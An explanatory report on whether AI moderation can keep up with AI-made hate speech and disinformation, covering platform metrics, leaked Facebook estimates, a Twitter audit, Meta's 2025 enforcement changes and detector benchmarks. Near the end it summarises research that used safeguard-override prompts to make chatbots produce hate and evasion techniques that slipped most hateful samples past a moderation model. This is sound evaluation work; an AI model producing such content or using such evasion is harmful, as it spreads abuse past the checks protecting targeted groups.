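# Can AI content moderation keep pace with AI-generated disinformation and hate speech?

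## The claim that good AI will beat bad AI, and the case against it

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break an online platform's rules, and of removing, hiding or labelling the ones that do. Platforms have handed a growing part of this work to artificial intelligence. Generative AI has meanwhile made the offending material cheap to produce: one person with a chatbot and an image generator can turn out fluent posts and realistic fake photographs by the thousand. Two kinds of material are at issue here. Hate speech is an attack on people for a protected trait such as race, religion or sex. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. (Misinformation is false content whatever the intent. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now calls hate speech "hateful conduct", and each platform draws the line in a different place.)

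Whether moderation can keep pace depends on whether machines can detect the content, whether platforms use them to do so, and how much AI-made disinformation and hate speech there is and what effects it has. Even a good detector protects nobody if the company that owns it switches it off, and detection failures do limited damage if there is little to catch.

### How moderation works

Large platforms almost always publish a post without checking it first, then take it down later if a person or a program notices it. The platform scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2018) calls this "publish-then-filter" in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*.

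Classifiers, models that give a post a score or a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful", do much of the detecting. Platforms have used them since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). The company sets the score thresholds, and software deletes posts that score above a very high one. Posts that score lower but still look suspicious may go to a human reviewer, or may stay up but be shown to fewer people. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Facebook product manager Arcadiy Kantor (2020) explained that the company's AI often acted on straightforward cases and ranked the others for reviewers by how widely a post was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely it was to break the rules.

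User reports catch some of what the classifiers miss. Facebook was receiving millions of them a week in 2020, but Kantor acknowledged their limits. People report rival sports teams and television spoilers, and in places with lower digital literacy they may not know that they can report anything. A post can also reach a large audience before anybody complains. Gillespie writes that human reviewers are commonly contractors who have a few seconds per case and usually see the image or sentence without its context.

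### LeCun's argument

In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at the New York Academy of Sciences about hate speech, terrorist propaganda, fake news and deepfakes. "AI is not really the problem here, it's actually the solution," he said (Fetty, 2024, *Yann LeCun Emphasizes the Promise of AI*). He added that the good side's AI must "stay ahead of the AI of the bad guys". He also preferred verifying legitimate content with something like a watermark to using tools that detect fakes.

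LeCun has also made a broader version of this claim, which people sometimes quote as if it were about moderation. He said "my good AI against your bad AI" in a February 2024 interview with TIME, in response to worries about the misuse of open-source models and about badly behaved AI in general. A month later he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "smart AI police" would deal with rogue AI. Both statements are predictions about a contest between future systems, whereas for moderation he could point to a track record.

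In May 2018 he said AI was "part of the answer, but only part". He said classifiers could block extremist videos and flag possible hate speech, but they missed irony and could not tell a hateful speech from a civil rights group's excerpt of it. On false news, AI was "nowhere near being able to solve that problem", according to Bloomberg's *AI 'Part of the Answer' to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says*.

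Older classifiers learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and few such examples existed for most of the world's languages. Newer ones use the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, and pretrain on raw text in many languages by learning to fill in missing words, which requires no human labels. Engineers then tune the model on labelled hate speech in the languages where they have it, and part of what it learns carries over to languages where they have little. Facebook (2020) reported that its AI "proactively" detected 94.7% of the hate speech it removed, up from 80.5% a year earlier and 24% in 2017. It credited this kind of multilingual pretraining, along with a system that steered training towards violations its earlier models had missed.

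LeCun has relied on those figures ever since. In 2023, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he gave them as 25% and 95%, called the systems "far from perfect", and said the progress was entirely due to large multilingual transformers. At the Academy, he gave them as 20 to 25% and 96%.

The rise is real, and his explanation for it is plausible. But the figures describe hate speech, nearly all of which people wrote themselves in those years. They don't measure disinformation, and they mostly predate the generative tools he was later asked about. Even if AI got much better at finding hateful posts, the claim that "AI is the solution" to machine-made propaganda is a forecast.

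### What 95% measures

LeCun told TIME that 95% was the proportion of hate speech "taken down automatically". Facebook's figure measured something narrower. Four different numbers get mixed up in this debate:

- The proactive rate is, of the content a platform acted on, the share it found before any user reported it.
- Recall is, of all the rule-breaking content that exists, the share that a system catches.
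- Precision is, of everything a system flags or removes, the share that does break the rules.
- Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content.

Suppose that users publish 1,000 hateful posts in a week. The platform removes 40 of them and leaves 960 up. Its AI found 38 of the 40 before any user reported them, so the proactive rate is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The AI's recall, measured by removals, is at most 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, even counting the two posts that users reported first.

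If the company then stops reading user reports, the two reported posts stay up and the platform removes only the 38 posts its AI found. The proactive rate rises to 100%, but recall falls to 3.8%. A rising proactive rate can therefore mean better AI, less attention to user reports, or both.

Calculating precision also requires counting the innocent posts removed by mistake. If the platform removed ten of those along with the 40 hateful ones, precision would be 80%. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to hateful posts. If hateful posts draw 5,000 of the platform's 10 million views in a week, prevalence is 0.05%. Prevalence can be that low even when recall is only 4%.

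LeCun's wording therefore differs from Facebook's metric in two ways. He presents a share of removed hate speech as a share of all hate speech, and he says software took down what it only found first, although a human reviewer may have made the decision.

### The Facebook Files

The example is close to what Facebook's own staff had estimated. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, gave the press and US regulators tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting on such documents became known as the Facebook Files. In one note from mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that the posts deleted by software accounted for only 2% of the views of hate speech on Facebook. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20% without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5%, according to Fox Business'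 *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of the Journal's report.

Haugen's complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission quote similar numbers as shares of hate speech itself. One internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, says the company deletes "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook" and calls that optimistic. Another, in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, says Facebook may act on "as little as 3-5% of hate". A share of posts differs from a share of views because one viral post can get more views than thousands of others combined, but both measures point to low recall.

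The Journal also found a real case of the second half of the worked example. Around 2019 Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to Fox Business, this inflated the AI's apparent success in public statistics. It probably doesn't account for most of the climb from 24% to 95%, given how much language models improved in those years, but nobody outside the company can work out how much it contributed from the published rate.

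Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, responded for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He argued that the right measure was how much hate speech people saw, not how much Facebook deleted. Views of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 in every 10,000. Facebook set a high bar for automatic removal because a lower one would penalize people who were describing or condemning hate speech. Below that bar, it reduced a post's reach or sent it for review. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

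Both sets of numbers were probably true. The leaked estimates show that Facebook's software deleted a small part of the hate speech on the site, so 95% was not the share of all hate speech that it caught. The estimates leave out posts that the platform had pushed down the feed, so they do not show that the rest circulated freely.

Prevalence captures that effect, which makes it the better guide to an average user's experience, but it is weaker as evidence about AI detection. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, credited the fall to better technology and to changes in the News Feed. A feed that favours posts from friends over political pages could lower prevalence without any classifier. The number also depends on Facebook's own definition of hate speech, which the company's own reviewers apply to a sample of views.

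A global average can also look excellent and still hide where the harm falls. When Facebook first published the metric in 2020, at 10 to 11 views in 10,000, the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, calculated that this could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week. Fortune (2020) reported Facebook's reply that people should not use such figures to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is fair for the average user, but the people whom hate speech targets are not average users. According to one of Haugen's documents, much anti-Muslim content in India was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

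### The case in principle

While the dispute over metrics is about how well one company's systems worked, other critics argue that no such system can do some parts of the job. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Congress that AI tools would take care of troll accounts, election interference, fake news and hate speech. *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, has a chapter on why that has not happened. (Kapoor had earlier worked on moderation AI at Facebook.) Better models would weaken some of their objections much more than others.

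AI moderation can fail because it misses context. A father photographed his toddler's infected genitals to send to a doctor, and Google's algorithms mistook the picture for child abuse imagery, closed his account and reported him to the police. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* offers this as one of thousands of such stories. Large language models (LLMs), general text models that can judge a post against a written policy, handle irony and quotation far better than the classifiers of 2018 did. Wihbey (2025), a scholar of platforms, sees generative AI as the first set of tools that might understand language well enough to deal with a problem of this size. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that the trouble with nuance may go away. But a model will still be able to weigh only the context it receives, and it cannot tell from a photograph alone whether the picture was sent to a doctor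 or kept in a stranger's collection.

Better models can solve only part of the problem of moderating speech across cultures. Multilingual training does help with languages that have little labelled data, as LeCun says. But companies have also put American and European users' safety first, a point from the book that The Book Review India's *AI is Everywhere* highlights, and a company can still choose not to build a Bengali classifier however good the models become. Part of the difficulty also lies with the human judgments that models learn from. Where competent people disagree about a label, even a stronger model has no right answer to learn. *Ethical scaling for content moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) describes how ambiguous the labelling of extreme speech is, and concludes that existing machine learning methods could not keep pace with hateful language, let alone get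 ahead of it.

Classifiers also fall behind events because they learn from past decisions. As Kantor put it, a word that was not a slur yesterday may become one tomorrow. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same complaint about LLMs, whose judgments rest on a "warped mirror of past language". Engineers can shorten this lag by retraining more often or by rewriting the model's instructions the same day. That may be enough for hate speech. Disinformation is harder, because in the first hours after an attack or an election nobody may yet know which claims are false, so a more capable model could not identify them either.

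Some users also evade moderation deliberately. Users of forums that promote eating disorders invented slang to slip past the filters, Kapoor says in the interview that Hendrix (2024) published as *AI Snake Oil*. LeCun's slogan addresses this objection most directly. His answer is that the good side will win the race by progressing faster, and it might. Platforms have the advantage of seeing accounts, timing and networks as well as text, but attackers can keep rewording a post until one version passes. LeCun also wants the best models to be open, which would give attackers access to them on the same day as defenders. When TIME's interviewer suggested that attack might prove easier than defence, he cited a study of bioweapons recipes, which is weak evidence about propaganda. Better models help both sides, so only measurement can show which is ahead at a given moment.

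The scale that Gillespie describes is the reason platforms automate moderation at all, but it also multiplies mistakes. Twitter's head of trust and safety said that at the company's size in 2014, a one-in-a-million chance came up 500 times a day. Gillespie cites a nudity detector with 94% accuracy that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent images. If one image in 1,000 breaks the rules, then out of a million images the detector catches 940 of the 1,000 bad ones but also flags 49,950 good ones, so its precision is under 2%. This explains Facebook's high threshold for automatic removal, which in turn helps explain the low recall in the leaked documents. Better models ease this trade-off but do not eliminate it. Gillespie adds that it matters who is affected by the errors: a detector that misreads black skin more often than white is a public problem even if its average score is excellent.

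His deeper claim is that these are value judgments, which companies should not automate "and perhaps cannot". Before Facebook took down the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War around 2016, its policy staff had discussed the image, decided against it and put it in the training material for moderators. Narayanan learned this from Gillespie's book, having assumed that a clumsy classifier had flagged it as a naked child. Facebook had enforced its rule accurately, and people were furious with the rule itself. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI "can't make policy, only implement it."

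Greater accuracy can't answer this objection, because accuracy can be measured only after somebody has decided what is allowed. Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, similarly argues that accuracy scores combine easy and hard cases, and that in the hard ones a platform needs legitimacy. LLMs also make it harder to separate making rules from applying them. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, argue that an LLM in effect generates "rules by the millions", tiny distinctions that no policy team wrote or reviewed. If so, AI is already making some policy, though nobody decided that it should.

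None of these critics wants to go back to moderation by hand. Narayanan thinks AI can take over much of the gruelling work now done by tens of thousands of reviewers, many of them in poor countries. He would keep people to hear appeals, since users whose posts were wrongly removed deserve a hearing, and to spot new kinds of speech that existing rules do not cover.

LeCun has moved some way towards the critics on where to draw the line. At Davos in January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he again cited the rise to 96% but said that it "probably went too far", because the systems were taking down too much legitimate speech. He said the right threshold depends on the country and on whether an election is near, and that Meta was changing its own so that people could argue about contested subjects even when some find the discussion offensive. He called disinformation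 a much more difficult problem. To address it, he backed a plan to have users write corrective notes under posts, partly because Meta had never thought it had "the legitimacy to decide what is right or wrong".

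## What audits and company reports show about moderation in practice

The leaked estimates of Facebook's low recall were internal, and nobody outside the company could repeat them. Twitter (now X) was easier to check because it gave academics wide access to public posts before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. One group used that access for the fullest outside audit of hate speech moderation so far.

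### One day on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on one day in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules. On average, 0.29% were hateful, which amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages, 11,000 of them violent. A user who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

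Five months later, the team looked up the tweets again and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Twitter removed at most that share, not counting anything it caught in the ten minutes before the researchers copied the tweets. The exact share is unknown because Twitter's data do not distinguish tweets the company deleted from tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter was certainly responsible for the 8.6% that disappeared when it suspended the accounts behind them. Those suspensions may have had little to do with hate, since Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of those who had not.

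Many harmless tweets also disappear within five months, and hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than similar neutral ones. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Scams and pornography may be easier to spot than hate. But Twitter wasn't concentrating on the clear cases of hate, since tweets that all three labellers had called hateful disappeared about as often as tweets that only one had. Violent hate didn't disappear more often than other hate either, although the main sample had only 60 violent tweets, too few to reveal a modest difference.

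Rosen defended Facebook by saying that it pushed doubtful posts down the feed instead of deleting them. Tonneau and colleagues looked for signs of this on Twitter. If Twitter had been hiding violent hate, those tweets should have received fewer likes and replies than comparable tweets, but they did not. Non-violent hate received slightly less engagement in one of the two samples.

### Why software could not moderate alone

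The team then asked whether the available software could have done better. They tested open-source classifiers and the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and kept the best performer in each language. They also tested GPT-5.1, an LLM that OpenAI released three years after the tweets. None of the classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate, but only by also flagging a lot of harmless material.

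As with Gillespie's nudity detector, much of the trouble is that the target is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At the audit's rate, a million tweets contain 2,900 hateful ones. The classifier flags 2,610 of these and 9,971 of the 997,100 others, so its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 21%. A platform that deleted everything the classifier flagged would remove nearly four non-hateful tweets for each hateful one. To reach 90% precision while still catching 90% of hateful tweets, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one non-hateful tweet in 3,400.

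Real classifiers fall well short of that, mainly because ordinary abuse looks like hate speech. Of the tweets that scored in the top 0.5%, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Other wrongly flagged tweets quoted hateful language without endorsing it. Even the human labellers agreed only moderately with one another.

Even when scores are too unreliable for deleting tweets, moderators can use them to choose which tweets to review. About half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. In the million-tweet example, moderators who read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

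Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, in which moderators start with tweets that score high and are already spreading. They assumed that three people review each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour and $20 an hour for English, or 60 cents a tweet. Preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of revenue. The same reduction in German would cost about $21 million, compared with a maximum fine of €50 million under the German law of the time. Covering all eight languages would cost roughly $400 million, or 7.9% of revenue. With the staff Twitter reported, the simulated system prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hate in the six languages with staffing figures.

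The paper concludes that "persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits." Its numbers seem to support the point about resources, since money could have bought a large reduction with software that already existed. But dismissing technical limits goes too far, because the cost of that reduction depends on how well the software ranks tweets. A better classifier puts more hate near the top of the review queue, so each moderator catches more of it. The simulation also assumes that moderators reach a tweet soon after it appears and that the majority of three judges it correctly. A maximum fine is also a weak deterrent if regulators seldom impose it.

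### The gap between languages

In the same simulation, moderation at reported staffing levels meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". This was partly because Twitter did not assign moderators in proportion to the volume of tweets, and partly because the classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce exposure to hate in German, whereas Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

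This prediction is based on staffing, and the data on actual removals neither confirm it nor rule it out. The share of hateful tweets that disappeared ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but those samples contained only 32 and 58 hateful tweets, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The staffing figures also date from 2023, after Musk's layoffs, so they probably understate Twitter's staffing when people posted the tweets.

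The audit shows moderation just before two large changes. Musk took control a month after the sample day, and ChatGPT appeared a month after that. The February 2023 recheck took place under Musk, but the old moderation team was in place for about the first month and had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate. The audit covers only text, and people must have written nearly all of it. If generative AI multiplies the number of posts, the cost of human review rises too.

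### Meta's retreat from proactive enforcement

In January 2025 Meta decided to use its detection systems less. It stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. For most other violations it would wait for users to complain. LeCun defended the change at Davos that month.

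Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest in any quarter since 2018. The narrower rules and the reduced searching must each account for some of that fall, but the total doesn't show how much. By the middle of the year, Meta had also cut wrongful enforcement in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its judgment doesn't improve. Social Media Today similarly called Meta's summary misleading because less enforcement also means more harm.

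Precision, the share of a company's removals that were correct, is a fairer measure. Meta began publishing it worldwide in late 2025, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one enforcement decision in eleven on Facebook was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) presented the errors more flatteringly, as less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter. For every 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

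Meta's 91% precision is far better than anything in the Twitter audit, but the two are hard to compare because Meta's figure covers every kind of violation, including some that are much easier to recognise than hate speech. Meta can also raise its precision by acting only when it is confident.

Meta reports that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, and that prevalence stayed level for most kinds of violation in the first half of 2026. Newer AI had one clear success with adult nudity on Facebook, which fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits this drop to LLMs that closed "enforcement gaps", but reports no such gain for hateful conduct.

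The stable figure for hate speech needs careful interpretation because Meta had narrowed its rules. Posts that it began allowing in January 2025 were no longer counted, so the figure could stay flat while users saw more content that would have been hate speech under the old rules. Changes in labelling can also affect measured prevalence. In late 2025 Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026 the company said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which should allow bigger samples. But if the measuring and moderating models both fail to detect the same coded insult, it will be missing from both the prevalence and enforcement figures.

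The proactive rate, on which LeCun based his case, has become less prominent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still lists it under hateful conduct, but the highlights of the 2026 editions feature precision and prevalence. Other figures allow a rough estimate of the rate for harmful content overall. Meta's systems proactively removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The corresponding figures for user reports are 3 million and 3.5 million. These must be reports that led to a removal, since Facebook alone was receiving millions of complaints a week in 2020. On that reading, the proactive rate across this content fell from about 92% to about 83%, even though the AI had not become any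 worse at finding hate speech.

Meta has given AI more of the work that human reviewers used to do. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI handled half of the company's content review by June 2026 and that Meta planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Tonneau and colleagues recommend instead that AI choose what to review and people make the decisions. There are signs of the errors they warn about. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. By November, Meta employees were also reporting wrongful deletions, according to *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026). Such complaints show that errors happen, but give little indication of whether human reviewers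 made fewer.

### Threats against members of Congress

The most detailed outside evidence on Meta's change comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, or CCDH, a campaign group that had predicted a surge in abuse. In 2026 it published an analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after January 2025. Violent threats quadrupled. The total number of comments also grew, however, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending political content again. Dividing Ynetnews's counts by those totals gives a less dramatic picture:

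| Type of comment | Before | After | Per million comments, before | Per million comments, after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 820 | 1,360 | 1.7-fold |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,140 | 5,360 | 1.7-fold |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,140 | 7,130 | none |

The fourfold rise matters most to a politician reading the comments, but the rate is a better test of whether moderation weakened, and it rose for threats and hate. The study has no comparison group, though, so angrier politics after a change of president could explain some of the rise. The flat rate for bullying is hard to explain either way. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* notes that Meta relaxed its enforcement against bullying too, and angrier users would presumably bully more.

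CCDH used two OpenAI models to label the comments, and a manual check found the labels about 79% accurate. This probably means that about a fifth of the flagged comments were mislabeled. The figure is unlikely to apply to all comments, because a 21% error rate would then mean about 1.6 million errors, and the models flagged only about 102,000 comments as abusive. If the share of flagged comments that were mislabeled was the same before and after, the totals are too high but the trend holds.

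Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased in 2025 and that it could not address a report it had not seen in advance, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). WIRED reported that Meta had received specific examples beforehand, and many of the comments the study highlighted disappeared shortly before publication. Meta's prevalence figure and CCDH's counts can both be correct, since comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

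User reports work only if the company acts on them. The Anti-Defamation League reported 253 items to Instagram, which removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Instagram said it lacked the capacity to review 20 of the reports. The League chose the items by its own standards, and Meta may have judged many of them to be within its rules, but that is less likely to explain the 20 unreviewed reports.

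### X, Community Notes and the Digital Services Act

Musk cut X's safety and moderation teams and relied more on Community Notes, which users write under misleading posts. Meta later adopted the same model, ending its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. The notes address false claims, so they do little about slurs or threats.

On X, a Community Note appears only after raters who usually disagree have both found it helpful, which guards against partisan notes but takes time. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a note cut reposts by about 46% once it appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%, because much of the spreading happened before the note appeared. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs draft notes, while human raters still decide which ones the public sees. AI can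 produce drafts sooner and for more posts, but those drafts must still wait for raters to agree.

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to make platforms account for choices like these. It requires the largest platforms to assess every year how their services spread illegal content or endanger elections and fundamental rights, to reduce those risks, and to pay for an independent audit. They must also publish moderation reports twice a year, with error rates for automated systems and the number of moderators for each EU language. Tonneau and colleagues took their staffing figures from one of X's reports under the Act.

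Enforcement has been slower. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for breaking transparency rules that include giving researchers access to data. A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues published their audit. Fining platforms over transparency does not necessarily get hate speech removed. Germany's earlier law required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, but its fines were for failures of reporting and procedure, and hateful posts in German stayed up on Twitter about as often as those in languages not covered by such a law.

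### Removal of AI-made hate

Very little of this evidence separates AI-made posts from the rest. An exception is *AI-Generated Antisemitism* by CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell collected 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, nearly all from June 2025 onwards. Platforms had removed 63.5% of them. The removal rate was 88.2% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X.

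The overall removal rate is higher than CyberWell's 2025 average for antisemitic posts, so AI-made hate does not seem unusually hard to remove. CyberWell advises caution because the collection had few posts from X and an unusually high number of violent posts, which platforms remove more readily. The sample was also not random. At most 64 of the posts came from X, so its 20% removal rate represents at most 13 removals.

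Delay was a bigger weakness than the final removal rate. Together, the posts drew over 30 million views, and those that openly glorified or incited violence often collected hundreds of thousands or millions of views before a platform removed them. The posts that stayed up tended to rely on mockery, coded language or a "#satire" tag.

In other cases, a platform has seen the post and misjudged it. Meta decided to leave up a deepfake video of a British local politician. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, overruled it because the video contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Detecting that the video was fake would not have settled whether it broke the rules on hate speech.

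## Tests of hate speech detectors, AI moderators and labels for AI-made content

Audits of live platforms reflect both the quality of the software and how the company chose to use it, while controlled tests isolate the software. Researchers assemble posts, label each one, run a detector over them and count its mistakes. The results measure the detector's ability on that sample, but they are a poor guide to how it would perform on a platform. Test sets contain far more hate than real feeds. Hate makes up between 24% and 69% of the texts in four common sets, compared with 0.29% of the tweets in the Twitter audit. The harmless texts in test sets are often unusually hard to classify. Most tests also don't include people rewriting posts after a detector catches them.

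### Bias and brittleness

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human annotators, who had marked ordinary dialect as rude. Annotators labeled fewer tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

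HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short texts that test specific abilities of hate speech detectors. Some negate a hateful statement, some quote one to condemn it, and some use a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. Classifiers at the time relied heavily on keywords, so they flagged many of these harmless texts.

Current LLMs get nearly all of HateCheck right. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports a score of 0.976 out of 1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The texts have been public for five years, so the model may have seen them in training, but the old complaint that AI cannot handle negation or quotation no longer applies to the best models.

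Reclaimed slurs in real posts are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs and four models built for moderation on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with those judgments and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and nearly all scored below zero on the n-word. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

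The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt gave only the task definition. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots. The models are also about two years old. A newer one would probably interpret the wording better, but it still could not tell who wrote a post from the post alone. These limitations do less to explain why the errors were worst on language reclaimed within Black communities, seven years after Sap's paper.

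### Machine-written hate

Most hate speech detectors were trained on posts written by people, so they might miss hate speech written by an LLM. *HateBench* (2025) tested this and reported that detectors did worse on text from newer LLMs. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study with nine models. They asked the models for text about 34 identity groups, using both plain prompts and prompts meant to override the models' safeguards. Of the 16,524 samples, 5,054 were hateful, 5,899 were not, and most of the rest were refusals.

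OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful samples at all. GPT-4 had produced 312 in the original study, so its safeguards have improved. But Mistral-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced 1,253 out of a possible 1,836, and four older downloadable models produced between 742 and 874 each. People can go on running their copies of those models whatever safeguards developers add to later ones. Refusals by some models therefore do not close off the supply. (GPT-OSS is downloadable too, so the difference isn't simply between open and closed models.)

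Becker and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. On the original study's samples, nine detectors scored between 0.72 and 0.84. Scores varied much more between the LLMs that wrote the text. The Perspective API scored 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on text from GPT-4, which looks like strong evidence that better LLMs write hate speech that is harder to detect.

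About half of that gap probably comes from the mix of samples. Roughly 72% of GPT-3.5's usable samples were hateful, compared with 30% of GPT-4's, and F1 falls when hate is rarer even if the detector is equally good. With the same error rates on both sets, Perspective would have scored about 0.89 on GPT-3.5's samples and 0.73 on GPT-4's. The detectors did worse on a set of human-written comments, scoring between 0.47 and 0.66, so there is little sign that hate is hard to detect just because a machine wrote it. That fits CyberWell's finding that platforms removed AI-made antisemitism at least as often as other antisemitic content.

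Deliberate evasion is a bigger weakness. Evasion techniques succeeded about five percentage points less often against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against its predecessor, but even the least effective technique got 71% of the hateful samples past the newer model.

### Moderating from a written policy

An LLM can take a platform's rules as text, along with a post, and judge whether the post breaks them. When the rules change, the LLM needs only the new text, whereas a trained classifier may need new labels and retraining. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) describe the appeal of using the same model for many platforms and communities, each with its own policy.

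Paschalides and colleagues compared the two approaches on four English datasets. They also tested Jev, a cheaper model that accepts written criteria but can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts.

| Test set | Kind of text | Share hateful | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Written for testing | 69% | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
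| Dynamic | Written to fool classifiers | 55% | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| HateXplain | Real posts | 31% | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| MHS | Real comments | 24% | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

The LLMs did very well on texts that people had written as tests, but much less well on real posts. Some of the shortfall must come from disputable human labels, since people disagree more about real posts than about purpose-made examples. But Luna over-flagged posts on HateXplain, much as GPT-5.1 over-flagged ordinary tweets. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol was more selective. It caught 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. When Sol had to separate hate from merely offensive language, it still labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful.

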